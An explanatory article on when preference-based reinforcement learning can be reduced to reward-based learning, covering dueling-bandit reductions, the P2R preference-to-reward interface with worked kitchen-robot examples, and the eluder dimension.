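# Reducing preference-based reinforcement learning to reward-based reinforcement learning: when can existing algorithms be reused?

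## What does it mean to reduce learning from preferences to learning from rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and somebody has to write the rule that produces it. Preference-based reinforcement learning does without that rule. A person looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and the agent has to learn good behaviour from such verdicts alone. A reduction from preferences to rewards tackles this problem by running an algorithm that researchers designed for rewards, plus a translating layer that turns verdicts into numbers. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that for a broad family of models of human judgement such a layer exists. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning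 from human feedback, the usual name for preference-based learning in work on language models.)

People use preferences because reward functions are hard to write, even for chores, and comparisons are often easier to give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the aim often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as trial and error, in which an engineer repeatedly adjusts the reward and watches what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could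 compare two clips more easily than they could score one, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the same reason for using comparisons to train language models.

### A kitchen robot as a decision process

Take a robot that tidies a kitchen. Theorists model its task as an episodic Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an episode length H and a table of transition probabilities. A state describes the kitchen at one moment, including where each cup and plate is, whether the dishwasher is open and where the robot stands. An action is a single move, such as picking up the nearest cup. After H actions the episode ends, and the next one starts in a newly messy kitchen. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, including the chance that the cup slips. "Markov" means that these chances depend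 only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The robot doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start and has to learn about them by acting.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions; Wang and colleagues also allow policies that take the whole episode so far into account. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, written τ, the sequence of states and actions from the first step to the last. Two runs of the same policy can produce different trajectories, since the cup may slip in one of them.

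In ordinary reinforcement learning, every step also brings a reward, which Wang and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. The total for an episode, r(τ), then lies between 0 and H, and the value of a policy is its expected total. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value. Suppose that H is 10 and that a careful policy always earns 6. A hasty policy earns 9 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half, when it breaks something, so its value is 5.5. If no policy has a value above 6, the careful one is optimal and the hasty one is 0.5-optimal. Theorists settle for ε-optimality because a finite number of episodes cannot determine the transition probabilities exactly.

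Wang and colleagues also consider a variant in which the reward is given for the whole trajectory, not for each step. This fits an owner who comes home and judges the evening's work as a whole.

### The comparison oracle

Now remove the reward. The robot acts in the same kitchen, with the same transition probabilities, but no number comes back. An algorithm can only show the owner two trajectories and receive a verdict. Wang and colleagues model the owner as a comparison oracle. They assume that a true reward function r exists, that the algorithm cannot see it, and that it governs the verdicts as follows:

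o ~ Bernoulli(σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))

Here o is the verdict, 1 if the owner prefers τ₁ and 0 if the owner prefers τ₂. Bernoulli(p) is a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The model uses a coin because people are inconsistent. An owner who sees the same two evenings again tomorrow may choose the other one.

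The most common choice of link function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert sets it out, the model gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and puts the probability that i beats j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ). The result is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one defeats the other. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

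| Reward gap r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) | Probability that the owner prefers τ₁ | "Wrong" verdicts expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none is wrong: the evenings are equally good |
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 |

So with a gap of 1, the owner picks the worse evening more than a quarter of the time. The curve is also much steeper near zero. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability of picking the better evening by 0.23, while increasing it from 5 to 6 raises that probability by about 0.004. Verdicts therefore provide a good deal of information about the size of small gaps but very little about the size of large ones.

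The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories. Adding 3 to every trajectory's reward leaves the probability of each comparison's outcome unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes the same limit for rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. Not knowing this level doesn't affect which policy is best, because the extra 3 raises the value of every policy equally.

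Wang and colleagues add the restriction that the oracle judges only trajectories the algorithm has produced by acting. The algorithm may not invent a kitchen scene because a comparison involving it would be statistically useful, since people may be poor judges of inputs unlike anything real (the paper's example is random pixels). Some of the results use an oracle that compares single state-action pairs, such as putting a cup in the dishwasher and leaving it in the sink, instead of whole trajectories.

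The model idealises the owner by assuming that the oracle always prefers one of the two trajectories. Christiano and colleagues let their evaluators call two clips equally good or decline to compare them, and left the declined pairs out of the data. Drago and colleagues object to discarding such answers. An owner choosing between a fast evening with a broken plate and a slow one with no breakage may find neither better overall, and the refusal then shows where two aims conflict. Drago and colleagues' model allows four answers and gives each trajectory several reward numbers instead of one. The 2023 theorem assumes the simpler oracle, with two answers and a single reward number.

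### Black-box reductions

The idea of a reduction predates its use in preference-based reinforcement learning. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes it as breaking a complex problem into simpler ones so that solving the simpler ones solves the complex one. The paper's standard example is classification. A program can sort photographs into ten kinds of kitchen object by using ten yes-or-no classifiers, one for cups, one for plates and so on, and choosing the kind whose classifier outputs yes. If the classifiers' average error rate is ε, the error rate on the problem with k kinds is at most (k − 1)ε. With ten kinds, an average error rate of 1% means an overall error rate of at most 9%. This bound holds whichever learning method produced the classifiers.

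A black-box reduction calls an existing algorithm as a subroutine without changing it. This suits reinforcement learning well because the algorithm only sends out actions and receives states and rewards. In the preference problem, the environment still supplies the states but not the rewards. If a layer between the environment and the algorithm can estimate the rewards well enough, the algorithm can run as before.

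According to *Designing Machine Learning Toolboxes* (2021), reductions are attractive in practice because any progress on the base algorithm immediately carries over to the new task. The same benefit applies to proofs. Reinforcement learning from rewards already has algorithms with guarantees for small finite problems, large problems with linear structure, and various more general classes. Once theorists prove that the translating layer works with every algorithm that meets some condition, they only need to check that each algorithm, including any new one, meets it.

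According to Wang and colleagues, papers on the theory of preference-based reinforcement learning before 2023 typically built specialised algorithms and analysed them directly, instead of reducing the problem to learning from rewards. This left open whether learning from preferences needed a separate theory. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims had published a black-box reduction from preference feedback to reward feedback in 2014, but for bandit problems, a simpler setting in which an episode is only one step long.

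A reduction can also fail if it gives the subroutine a problem that it can't solve. In a small example from Beygelzimer and colleagues, three classes sit at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and each classifier can only cut the line once. No single cut separates class 2 from the other two, so training one classifier per class works badly, although separating the classes pair by pair works. With preferences, the corresponding danger is that the reward labels are slightly wrong. A proof that an algorithm succeeds with correct rewards may not hold for estimated ones, so Wang and colleagues reduce the preference problem to "robust" reward-based learning, which tolerates small errors in the rewards.

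### Episodes and comparisons

The sample complexity of an algorithm that learns from preferences is the number of episodes it runs in the environment before it has a near-optimal policy. Its query complexity is the number of comparisons it asks human evaluators to make. The two don't always vary independently. In the setting of *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), for instance, each episode ends with one comparison, so both counts rise together.

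Human feedback should be counted separately from the agent's experience because feedback takes far more of people's time. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced that work, reports that a simulated backflip took 900 bits of feedback. If each bit is one comparison, that is 45 to 75 minutes of somebody's time, consistent with the hour or so that the original paper reports for such behaviours. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. If a simulated kitchen robot instead needed a million episodes and its owner spent four seconds judging each one, the judging would take roughly 1,100 hours. It would probably take longer still, because an evening of tidying takes longer to watch than a two-second clip.

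So a phrase like "little extra cost" has to specify whether it refers to episodes or comparisons. For episodes, a natural baseline is the number the same algorithm would need if it received the rewards, and "no extra cost" means matching that number. For comparisons, the baseline is zero, because an algorithm that receives rewards doesn't need any, so every comparison is extra. A theorist can hope to show that the number of comparisons stays moderate, and above all that it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

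### The question of 2023 and its answer

Reductions also let us compare how hard problems are. If a method for problem B can be efficiently turned into a method for problem A, then A is not much harder than B. Complexity theory uses reductions this way to define classes such as P and NP, as *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) notes.

Preferences are easy to simulate from rewards. Given the rewards of two trajectories and the link function σ, we can apply σ to the difference in rewards and sample a preference with the resulting probability. This reproduces the oracle exactly, so any algorithm that learns from preferences can also learn from rewards. Recovering rewards from preferences is harder. When the oracle prefers one trajectory to another, the reward gap could be 0.1 or 5, or even negative, because the oracle's answer is random. Preferences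 therefore seem to contain less information than rewards, which leads Wang and colleagues to ask, "Is preference-based RL more difficult than reward-based RL?"

Their answer has two parts. The first covers preferences that come from a hidden reward through a known link function. For these, they construct a preference-to-reward interface, a layer that gives an existing algorithm approximate rewards and queries the evaluator only when necessary. The algorithm needs the same number of episodes as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on the link function, the complexity of the reward function and how much error the algorithm tolerates.

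The other part concerns preferences that no reward function explains, as when the owner prefers Monday's tidying to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's and Wednesday's to Monday's. No policy is then optimal in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that is preferred to each other policy at least half the time, and they show that methods for two-player games with rewards can find one.

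The paper's abstract describes the reduction as having "small or no extra costs", which is fair for episodes in the hidden-reward case but more optimistic for comparisons. The evidence consists of theorems that give upper limits on what is needed under stated assumptions, and the paper reports no trials with human evaluators. In the conclusion, which is more careful than the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that they have partially answered their question and that learning from preferences "may not be more difficult".

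Later work by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also assumes a subroutine that solves reward-based problems, but chooses comparisons differently. It adds randomised exploration and picks comparisons in batches based on how informative they are. In the paper's experiments, the method was competitive with learning from true rewards and needed few comparisons.

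## Why can comparisons not simply be used as rewards?

The simplest translating layer would show the owner each new episode alongside another, then give the agent a reward of 1 if the owner prefers the new episode and 0 otherwise. This works in certain one-step problems, and the first reductions from preferences to rewards relied on it. But the agent can learn the wrong policy when the problem has several steps and the link function is realistic.

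### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, each episode is a single step, or round, in which the learner picks one of K options, called "arms", and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. The learner's regret after T rounds is the total reward it has missed by not picking the best arm every time. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows like log T or √T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

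In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, give the example of a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and uses the user's clicks to decide which method wins. Each arm x has a hidden average utility μ(x) between 0 and 1. The user experiences both arms, so the regret of a round is the gap between the best arm's utility and the average utility of the two arms played. Regret is zero only when the learner plays the best arm against itself, which provides no information.

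Their main results assume a linear link function:

P(y beats x) = (1 + μ(y) − μ(x))/2

Suppose that x stays the same from round to round, and that each win for y counts as a reward of 1 and each loss as 0. The average reward of y is then μ(y)/2 plus a constant that does not depend on y. Each duel therefore gives a noisy but unbiased measurement of μ(y), up to this halving and shift. If x has utility 0.5, arms with utilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 win 65%, 50% and 35% of their duels. The arms keep their order and the gaps between them are halved, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn from these wins and losses as it would from rewards.

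*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows in an appendix that the conversion also works in the other direction. An ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 can be turned into a dueling bandit by pulling two arms, declaring the one with the higher reward the winner and tossing a coin if they tie. The winning probabilities then match the linear link exactly. Any dueling algorithm for this link therefore yields an ordinary bandit algorithm that uses twice as many rounds and has exactly twice the regret. This means that known limits on how well ordinary bandit algorithms can do also apply to duels, up to a constant factor.

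### Doubler, MultiSBM and Sparring

In practice x can't stay fixed, because a mediocre x would add to the regret in every round. Ailon and colleagues proposed three reductions that let both arms improve.

Doubler divides time into phases of 2, 4, 8, ... rounds. In each phase, a restarted bandit algorithm chooses the right arm, and the left arm is drawn at random from the right arms played in the previous phase. The left arm's distribution is fixed within a phase, so the comparison outcomes remain valid rewards. Its quality lags one phase behind the right arm's. Because of the restarts, Doubler's regret bound grows like log² T if the bandit algorithm's regret grows like log T. If the algorithm's regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler adds only a constant factor. The method also works with infinitely many arms.

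MultiSBM is for a finite set of arms and runs K copies of the bandit algorithm, one per arm. The right arm of one round becomes the left arm of the next, and the copy that belongs to this arm picks the new right arm and receives the result of the duel. Each copy therefore always faces the same left arm. Ailon and colleagues proved that for large T the total regret is about the same as for a single copy, rather than K times as large. A good right arm becomes a good left arm in the next round, so the copy belonging to the best arm soon handles almost all the duels. The proof requires a bandit algorithm that is very unlikely to play a bad arm far too many times. UCB, a standard method that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, meets this condition after a small adjustment.

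Sparring is the simplest reduction. One copy of the bandit algorithm chooses the left arm and another chooses the right. The copy whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. For fixed utilities, the 2014 paper only conjectures how well Sparring performs, because each copy's rewards depend on another copy that is also learning. An arm that wins 65% of its duels while the other copy chooses weaker arms wins only 50% once both copies choose it.

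Sparring nevertheless had the lowest regret in all sixteen settings of the paper's experiments, which compared the three reductions with two specialised dueling algorithms. The experiments used six arms, up to 32,000 rounds and 400 runs per setting. Fifteen settings combined five sets of utilities with three link functions, and the sixteenth used preferences estimated from a working search engine. One link function was the logistic curve, but this was a mild test because the curve is almost straight over the range used. The utilities lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so they differed by at most 0.6. At that gap the logistic curve gives 0.646, and its tangent at zero gives 0.65.

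### When the opponent is learning too

Under a linear link, a change of opponent raises or lowers every arm's win rate by the same amount, so the gaps between arms stay fixed. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, developed a bandit algorithm that handles such shifts, and proved that Sparring with two copies of it has optimal regret, up to a constant factor, whether the utilities are fixed or change arbitrarily. They also built environments in which UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard method, had almost linear regret. Sparring can therefore reuse existing algorithms, but only those with guarantees for rewards that change over time.

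*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) extended the same reduction to preferences that no utilities explain. Regret here is the average probability that a benchmark arm k would have beaten each of the two arms played, minus one half. Each copy receives a loss of 1 when its arm loses and 0 when it wins, so the two losses always add up to 1. If each copy had instead played k against its actual opponent, the expected losses would have added up to 2 minus the sum of k's two win probabilities. The difference between these sums is exactly twice the dueling regret, so the expected dueling regret is the average of the two copies' ordinary regrets, for any table of preferences.

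With Tsallis-INF as the subroutine, the regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 even if the preferences change from round to round. If the preferences are fixed and there is a Condorcet winner (an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time), the regret grows only logarithmically. In Saha and Gaillard's experiments with ten arms, the method generally outperformed four specialised dueling algorithms.

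Running two independent copies can fail when there are several steps. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study a learner that compares two arms at every state, where the pair shown also affects the next state. For example, a pair of recommendations may influence what a user looks at next. Suppose a good policy plays arm 1 against itself half the time and arm 2 against itself otherwise. Two copies that each pick an arm at random would compare arm 1 with arm 2 in half the rounds, and those mixed pairs may lead to states the good policy never reaches. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore optimise over pairs and include some random comparisons in the policy at every state. They score each arm by its chance of beating a random opponent. For known transition probabilities, their regret bound grows like T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on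 it by more than logarithmic factors. The main term is larger by a factor of H^(1/3) than it would be if the pairs didn't affect the next state. This problem is related to comparing whole trajectories, but neither reduces directly to the other.

### What a curved link does

A nonlinear link, such as the logistic function σ, distorts the reward gap. If the kitchen robot's owner repeatedly compares an evening τ with a fixed reference evening τ₀, the share of comparisons that τ wins converges to σ(r(τ) − r(τ₀)), not to r(τ) − r(τ₀). More comparisons reduce the noise but don't remove this distortion.

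Using comparisons as rewards does little harm in a one-step problem with fixed utilities, since σ rises with the reward and the best arm still wins most often. Ailon and colleagues extended MultiSBM to some other link functions under this assumption. But when a policy's results depend on chance, its win rate can misrepresent its value, because σ is curved and averaging its values gives a different answer from applying it to the average reward.

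The careful and hasty policies from the earlier example show this. The careful policy always earns 6, while the hasty one earns 9 or 2 and averages 5.5. The table gives their win rates against two possible reference evenings, using the logistic link and a linear link, (1 + gap/10)/2, scaled for gaps between −10 and 10.

| Reward of the reference evening | Link function | Careful policy wins | Hasty policy wins |
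|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | linear | 35% | 32.5% |
| 9 | logistic | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | linear | 70% | 67.5% |
| 2 | logistic | 98% | 75% |

With the linear link, the careful policy leads by 2.5 percentage points whichever evening serves as the reference. With the logistic link and a reference worth 9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each win will learn the hasty policy. Comparing the two policies directly wouldn't always help either. If the hasty policy earned 9 in 60% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, its value would be only 5.4, but it would beat the careful policy about 57% of the time.

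The remedy is to apply the inverse of σ, which undoes the curve. This doesn't work on a single verdict, which gives an estimated probability of exactly 0 or 1 and therefore an infinite gap, so we have to average many verdicts first. If an evening wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the reference, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If the true gap is 5, all 100 verdicts will agree about half the time, and then we can conclude only that the gap is large.

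Another way to handle the curve is to compare things that are almost equal, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) considers comparisons between nearby settings of continuous parameters, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. Its reduction turns the comparison results into approximate gradients (estimates of which direction improves the result), which standard gradient-based algorithms can use. A reinforcement learning algorithm can't always arrange such close comparisons, because it needs a reward for whatever trajectory the environment has just produced.

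### Treating a pair of policies as one action

Another idea is to let a single learner choose both policies. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) describes this "obvious" reduction and proves that it fails. In the kitchen example, two copies of the kitchen run side by side. Each state is a pair of kitchen states, and each action is a pair of moves, one in each kitchen. The owner's verdict on the two evenings is the feedback for the pair, so an existing algorithm can search for the pair of policies with the best feedback.

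Dueling regret, however, is the gap between the best policy's value and the average value of the two policies played. Suppose a careful policy always earns 6, a sloppy one always earns 5 and an idle one always earns 1. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the following results.

| First policy | Second policy | Chance that the first wins | Regret per duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.50 | 0 |
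| careful | sloppy | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| sloppy | idle | 0.982 | 3 |
| careful | idle | 0.993 | 2.5 |

The learner settles on the careful policy against the idle one, because no other pair gives the first policy a better chance of winning. Its regret is about 2,500 after 1,000 duels and about 5,000 after 2,000. The learner avoids the pair with zero regret because the first policy in that pair wins only half the time.

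Kausik and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond the example. The largest possible difference in value between two policies is the best policy's value minus the worst's. An algorithm that succeeds at maximising this difference must choose pairs that approach both extremes, so the second policy keeps adding a fixed amount of regret per duel. Every algorithm that does well on the doubled problem therefore has linear dueling regret, unless all policies have the same value.

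This failure matters less to someone who only wants a good policy at the end, because they can keep the first policy in the pair, which does approach the best one, and discard the second. It is serious when people experience both options during learning, as users of a deployed system do. The idle policy is also a poor baseline under a curved link. The careful and sloppy policies have win rates of 0.993 and 0.982 against it, which are hard to tell apart, whereas the careful policy has a win rate of 0.73 in a direct duel with the sloppy one.

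Sparring avoids this problem because it also rewards its second copy for winning. Kausik and colleagues' algorithm instead maintains a confidence set of all the models of the environment and the reward that are still consistent with the data. In each round, it keeps only the policies that would be optimal under at least one of these models. From those, it picks the pair whose difference in value varies most across the models, runs both policies, and uses the result of the comparison to shrink the confidence set.

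In the kitchen example, the algorithm drops the idle policy once that policy is no longer the best under any remaining model. It then compares the careful policy with the sloppy one until it can rule out the sloppy one. Both policies in a duel are candidates for the best, so one can be much worse than the best only if the remaining models still differ considerably, and in that case the duel is informative. With a suitable confidence set, the regret grows like √T.

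This repair reuses less of the existing algorithm than a black-box reduction would. It needs an "optimistic" algorithm, one that already uses confidence sets or uncertainty bonuses, and it replaces that algorithm's rule for choosing policies. Kausik and colleagues therefore call it a white-box reduction.

### Comparing every episode

A black-box method can produce usable rewards by asking the owner, after each episode, to compare the new trajectory many times with a fixed reference trajectory. The layer averages the verdicts, applies the inverse of σ and passes the result to the algorithm as the reward. With enough comparisons the errors are small, and the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards.

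Wang and colleagues point out two defects. First, the human work grows in proportion to the number of episodes. At four seconds per comparison, a million episodes with 100 comparisons each would take about 111,000 hours, or more than 55 years of full-time work. Second, training has to stop and wait for people at every iteration, because the algorithm uses the latest rewards to decide what to do next. With 100 judges working at once, each wait would be only four seconds, but the judges would have to stay on call around the clock for 46 days.

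Learning a complete reward function before training would remove the waiting, but it requires a varied set of trajectories that nobody has collected yet. The brute-force method also uses most of its comparisons on evenings that resemble earlier ones. When the robot loads the same cups into the same dishwasher for the thousandth time, the owner still has to judge the result 100 times, even though the earlier judgments determine its reward quite accurately.

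## How can comparisons be turned into reliable reward labels?

Wang and colleagues' preference-to-reward interface (P2R) avoids the brute-force layer's repetitive comparisons by keeping every reward function consistent with the owner's verdicts so far. If these functions roughly agree on the reward for a new evening, P2R takes the label from one of them. If they disagree, it queries the owner again.

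P2R therefore has to start with a set of possible reward functions, called the reward class and written R. For the kitchen robot, R might contain every function that scores an evening by a weighted sum of clean plates, broken plates and minutes taken. Wang and colleagues assume that R contains the true reward function, written r\*. The brute-force layer doesn't need this assumption, because it measures each trajectory separately.

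### The interface line by line

Whenever the reward-based algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, it sends τ to P2R, which returns a number called the label. Three settings control the process: a tolerance ε₀, a number of repetitions m and a threshold β.

1. Before learning starts, P2R runs one episode with random actions and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a fixed baseline. It also sets B, the set of reward functions that are still possible, equal to R.
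2. When a trajectory τ arrives, P2R looks for it in a cache of past labels. If τ is there, P2R returns the stored label.
3. If τ is new, P2R considers the gap r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in B. If the largest and smallest gaps differ by less than 2ε₀, it picks any r in B, returns that function's gap as the label and stores it in the cache. Nobody has to compare anything.
4. If the gaps differ by 2ε₀ or more, the owner compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R computes ō, the share of comparisons that τ wins, and inverts the link function. The label r̂ is the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to ō.
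5. P2R stores this label too, and then updates B. A function r stays in B only if

Σₖ (r(τₖ) − r(τ₀) − r̂ₖ)² ≤ β,

where the sum runs over all the trajectories that the owner has compared with τ₀ so far.

The labels are reward gaps because verdicts depend only on differences in reward. Using the same baseline for every label gives them all the same offset, so the algorithm can compare them. Both trajectories in each comparison come from real episodes, as the oracle requires. The limits of −H and H in step 4 keep the label finite when τ wins or loses all m comparisons.

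P2R caches the labels from step 3 but leaves them out of the sum in step 5. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining functions to produce each of these labels, so the label is not evidence against the other functions. The cache keeps the labels consistent. Without it, the same evening could receive 0.4 today and 0.5 next week, depending on which function P2R picked.

The interface also works for algorithms that require a reward at every step, where τ and τ₀ are each a single state-action pair.

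Step 3 can be hard to compute when R is large, because P2R has to find the two remaining functions that disagree most about τ. It is manageable if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the conditions on the weights then define a convex region, and P2R can find the largest and smallest gap in that region by solving two standard optimisation problems. The computation is not guaranteed to be manageable if R is a class of neural networks.

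### A run with four candidates

Suppose that R contains only four reward functions, A, B, C and D, that the link is logistic and that ε₀ is 0.1. Wang and colleagues set β to ε₀²/4, which is 0.0025 here. The table gives the gap between each of two new trajectories and the baseline under each candidate. A is the true reward function, but P2R isn't given this information.

| Candidate | Gap of τ₁ to τ₀ | Gap of τ₂ to τ₀ | After the comparisons on τ₁ |
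|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.8 | 0.4 | stays |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | stays |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | removed |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | removed |

The reward-based algorithm first produces τ₁. The candidates' gaps range from 0.2 to 0.8, and this difference of 0.6 exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the owner compares τ₁ with τ₀ repeatedly. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, τ₁ wins about 69% of the time, and the label is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. A and B fit this label exactly. C and D miss it by 0.6, and P2R removes them because their squared error of 0.36 is far above 0.0025.

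Then the algorithm produces τ₂. A and B give gaps of 0.4 and 0.5, which differ by only 0.1, so P2R returns one of the two without querying the owner. If it returns B's value, the label is wrong by 0.1. P2R never determines which function is true, and it doesn't need to as long as the algorithm tolerates errors of up to 0.2. If the algorithm produces τ₁ again, P2R reuses the cached label.

The number of trajectories the owner has to judge depends on which candidate is true. If C is true, τ₁ would win about 55% of its comparisons, which would leave C and D. These differ by 0.8 on τ₂, so the owner would have to judge τ₂ as well. The order can also matter. If A is true and the owner judges τ₂ first, the label of 0.4 would rule out all the other candidates at once.

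The threshold β is strict. A stays in the set only if the label is within 0.05 of 0.8, so τ₁ has to win between 67.9% and 70.1% of its comparisons. By a normal approximation, a 95% chance of this requires roughly 7,000 comparisons. Far fewer would distinguish a 69% win rate from a 55% one, but the algorithm's settings have to work for any reward class, including those with many similar candidates.

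P2R can fail if R doesn't contain the true reward function. Suppose the true gap of τ₁ in the example is 0.5. The label will be near 0.5, all four candidates will miss it by about 0.3, and P2R will remove them all. The algorithm has no rule for an empty set. The failure is harder to notice if the true gaps are 0.8 for τ₁ and 0 for τ₂. A and B both remain after the comparisons on τ₁. Because they nearly agree on τ₂, P2R returns 0.4 or 0.5 for it without querying the owner, so the mistake goes undetected even though τ₂ is no better than the baseline.

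### Eluder dimension

With a finite number N of candidate functions, the owner judges at most N − 1 trajectories, however many episodes the algorithm runs. P2R queries the owner only if two remaining functions have gaps at least 2ε₀ apart. The new label can be within √β = ε₀/2 of at most one of these gaps, so P2R removes at least one of the two functions.

This argument fails for infinite classes, such as all weighted sums of three features, because each round of comparisons may remove infinitely many functions and still leave infinitely many. The eluder dimension instead measures how long new trajectories can keep causing disagreement.

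Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They describe a politician who wants to hide her true position from reporters but must tell them something new each time, meaning something that doesn't clearly follow from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension measures how long she can continue before the reporters work out her position.

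Formally, let F be a class of functions on a set X. A point x is ε-independent of the points x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and g with

√(Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε and |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

In other words, f and g nearly agree on all the earlier points taken together but still differ noticeably at x. Knowing the earlier values therefore doesn't settle the value at x. The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of the points before it. (Wang and colleagues write ≥ ε where Russo and Van Roy write > ε, which matters only for exact ties.)

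The dimension of a vector space is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which each is linearly independent of those before it. Eluder dimension extends this definition to nonlinear functions and approximate independence, as *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) explains.

In the four-candidate example, the gap functions have eluder dimension 2 at ε = 0.1. C and D agree on τ₁ and differ by 0.8 on τ₂, so the candidates can disagree on τ₁ and then still disagree on τ₂. The dimension describes the worst case, so it is 2 even though the owner had to judge only one trajectory when A was true.

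A class can have a large eluder dimension even if it is simple by other measures. Russo and Van Roy give an example with n actions, where exactly one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. In the kitchen, the owner might like exactly one of 500 ways to arrange a shelf. Predicting the owner's opinion of a random arrangement is easy, since always predicting dislike is right 499 times out of 500. But each disliked arrangement rules out only one candidate, and the eluder dimension is 500. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard it is to learn to predict, is only 1.

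The order of the trajectories can also make the sequence long. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) discusses threshold functions, which are 0 below some cut-off and 1 from there on. Suppose that the owner is satisfied once at least i plates are clean, for some unknown i. A slowly improving robot might clean 1 plate, then 2, then 3, up to 100. If the owner remains dissatisfied throughout, it is always possible that one more plate will be enough, so P2R has to ask about all 100 evenings. Someone who could choose the evenings would start with 50 plates and halve the range each time, which would take about 7 questions. P2R can't do this because the reward-based algorithm chooses which trajectories to produce.

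### Tables, linear rewards and larger classes

If the reward is a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and the owner compares single pairs, the eluder dimension is at most the number of entries. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) explains that this is because every point depends on itself. Once a pair is in the sequence, two functions that nearly agree on the points already in it must also nearly agree on that pair. A kitchen with 200 states and 5 actions has 1,000 entries, so the owner would have to judge at most 1,000 pairs.

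A table with one entry per trajectory would be far too large, because 1,000 state-action pairs and 10 steps allow up to 10³⁰ trajectories. But if a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for the pairs it visits, it depends only on how often each pair occurs. The reward is then a linear function of 1,000 features, and the eluder dimension is again about 1,000, up to a logarithmic factor.

A linear reward has the form r(τ) = θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. Russo and Van Roy showed that its eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). Roughly, a new trajectory can cause disagreement only if its features point in a direction that earlier trajectories have barely covered, and there are only d independent directions. The logarithm appears because a direction may need covering more than once before the remaining uncertainty falls below ε.

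"About d" is a statement about growth, and the proven limits contain sizeable constants. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) restates the limit for linear functions as

3d · e/(e − 1) · ln(3 + 3(2C/ε)²) + 1,

where C is the largest possible length of θ. With ten features, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 338. The same paper lists a limit for quadratic functions of p features, which grows roughly like p². A quadratic reward would allow for interactions, for example if a broken plate mattered more on evenings when few plates were clean.

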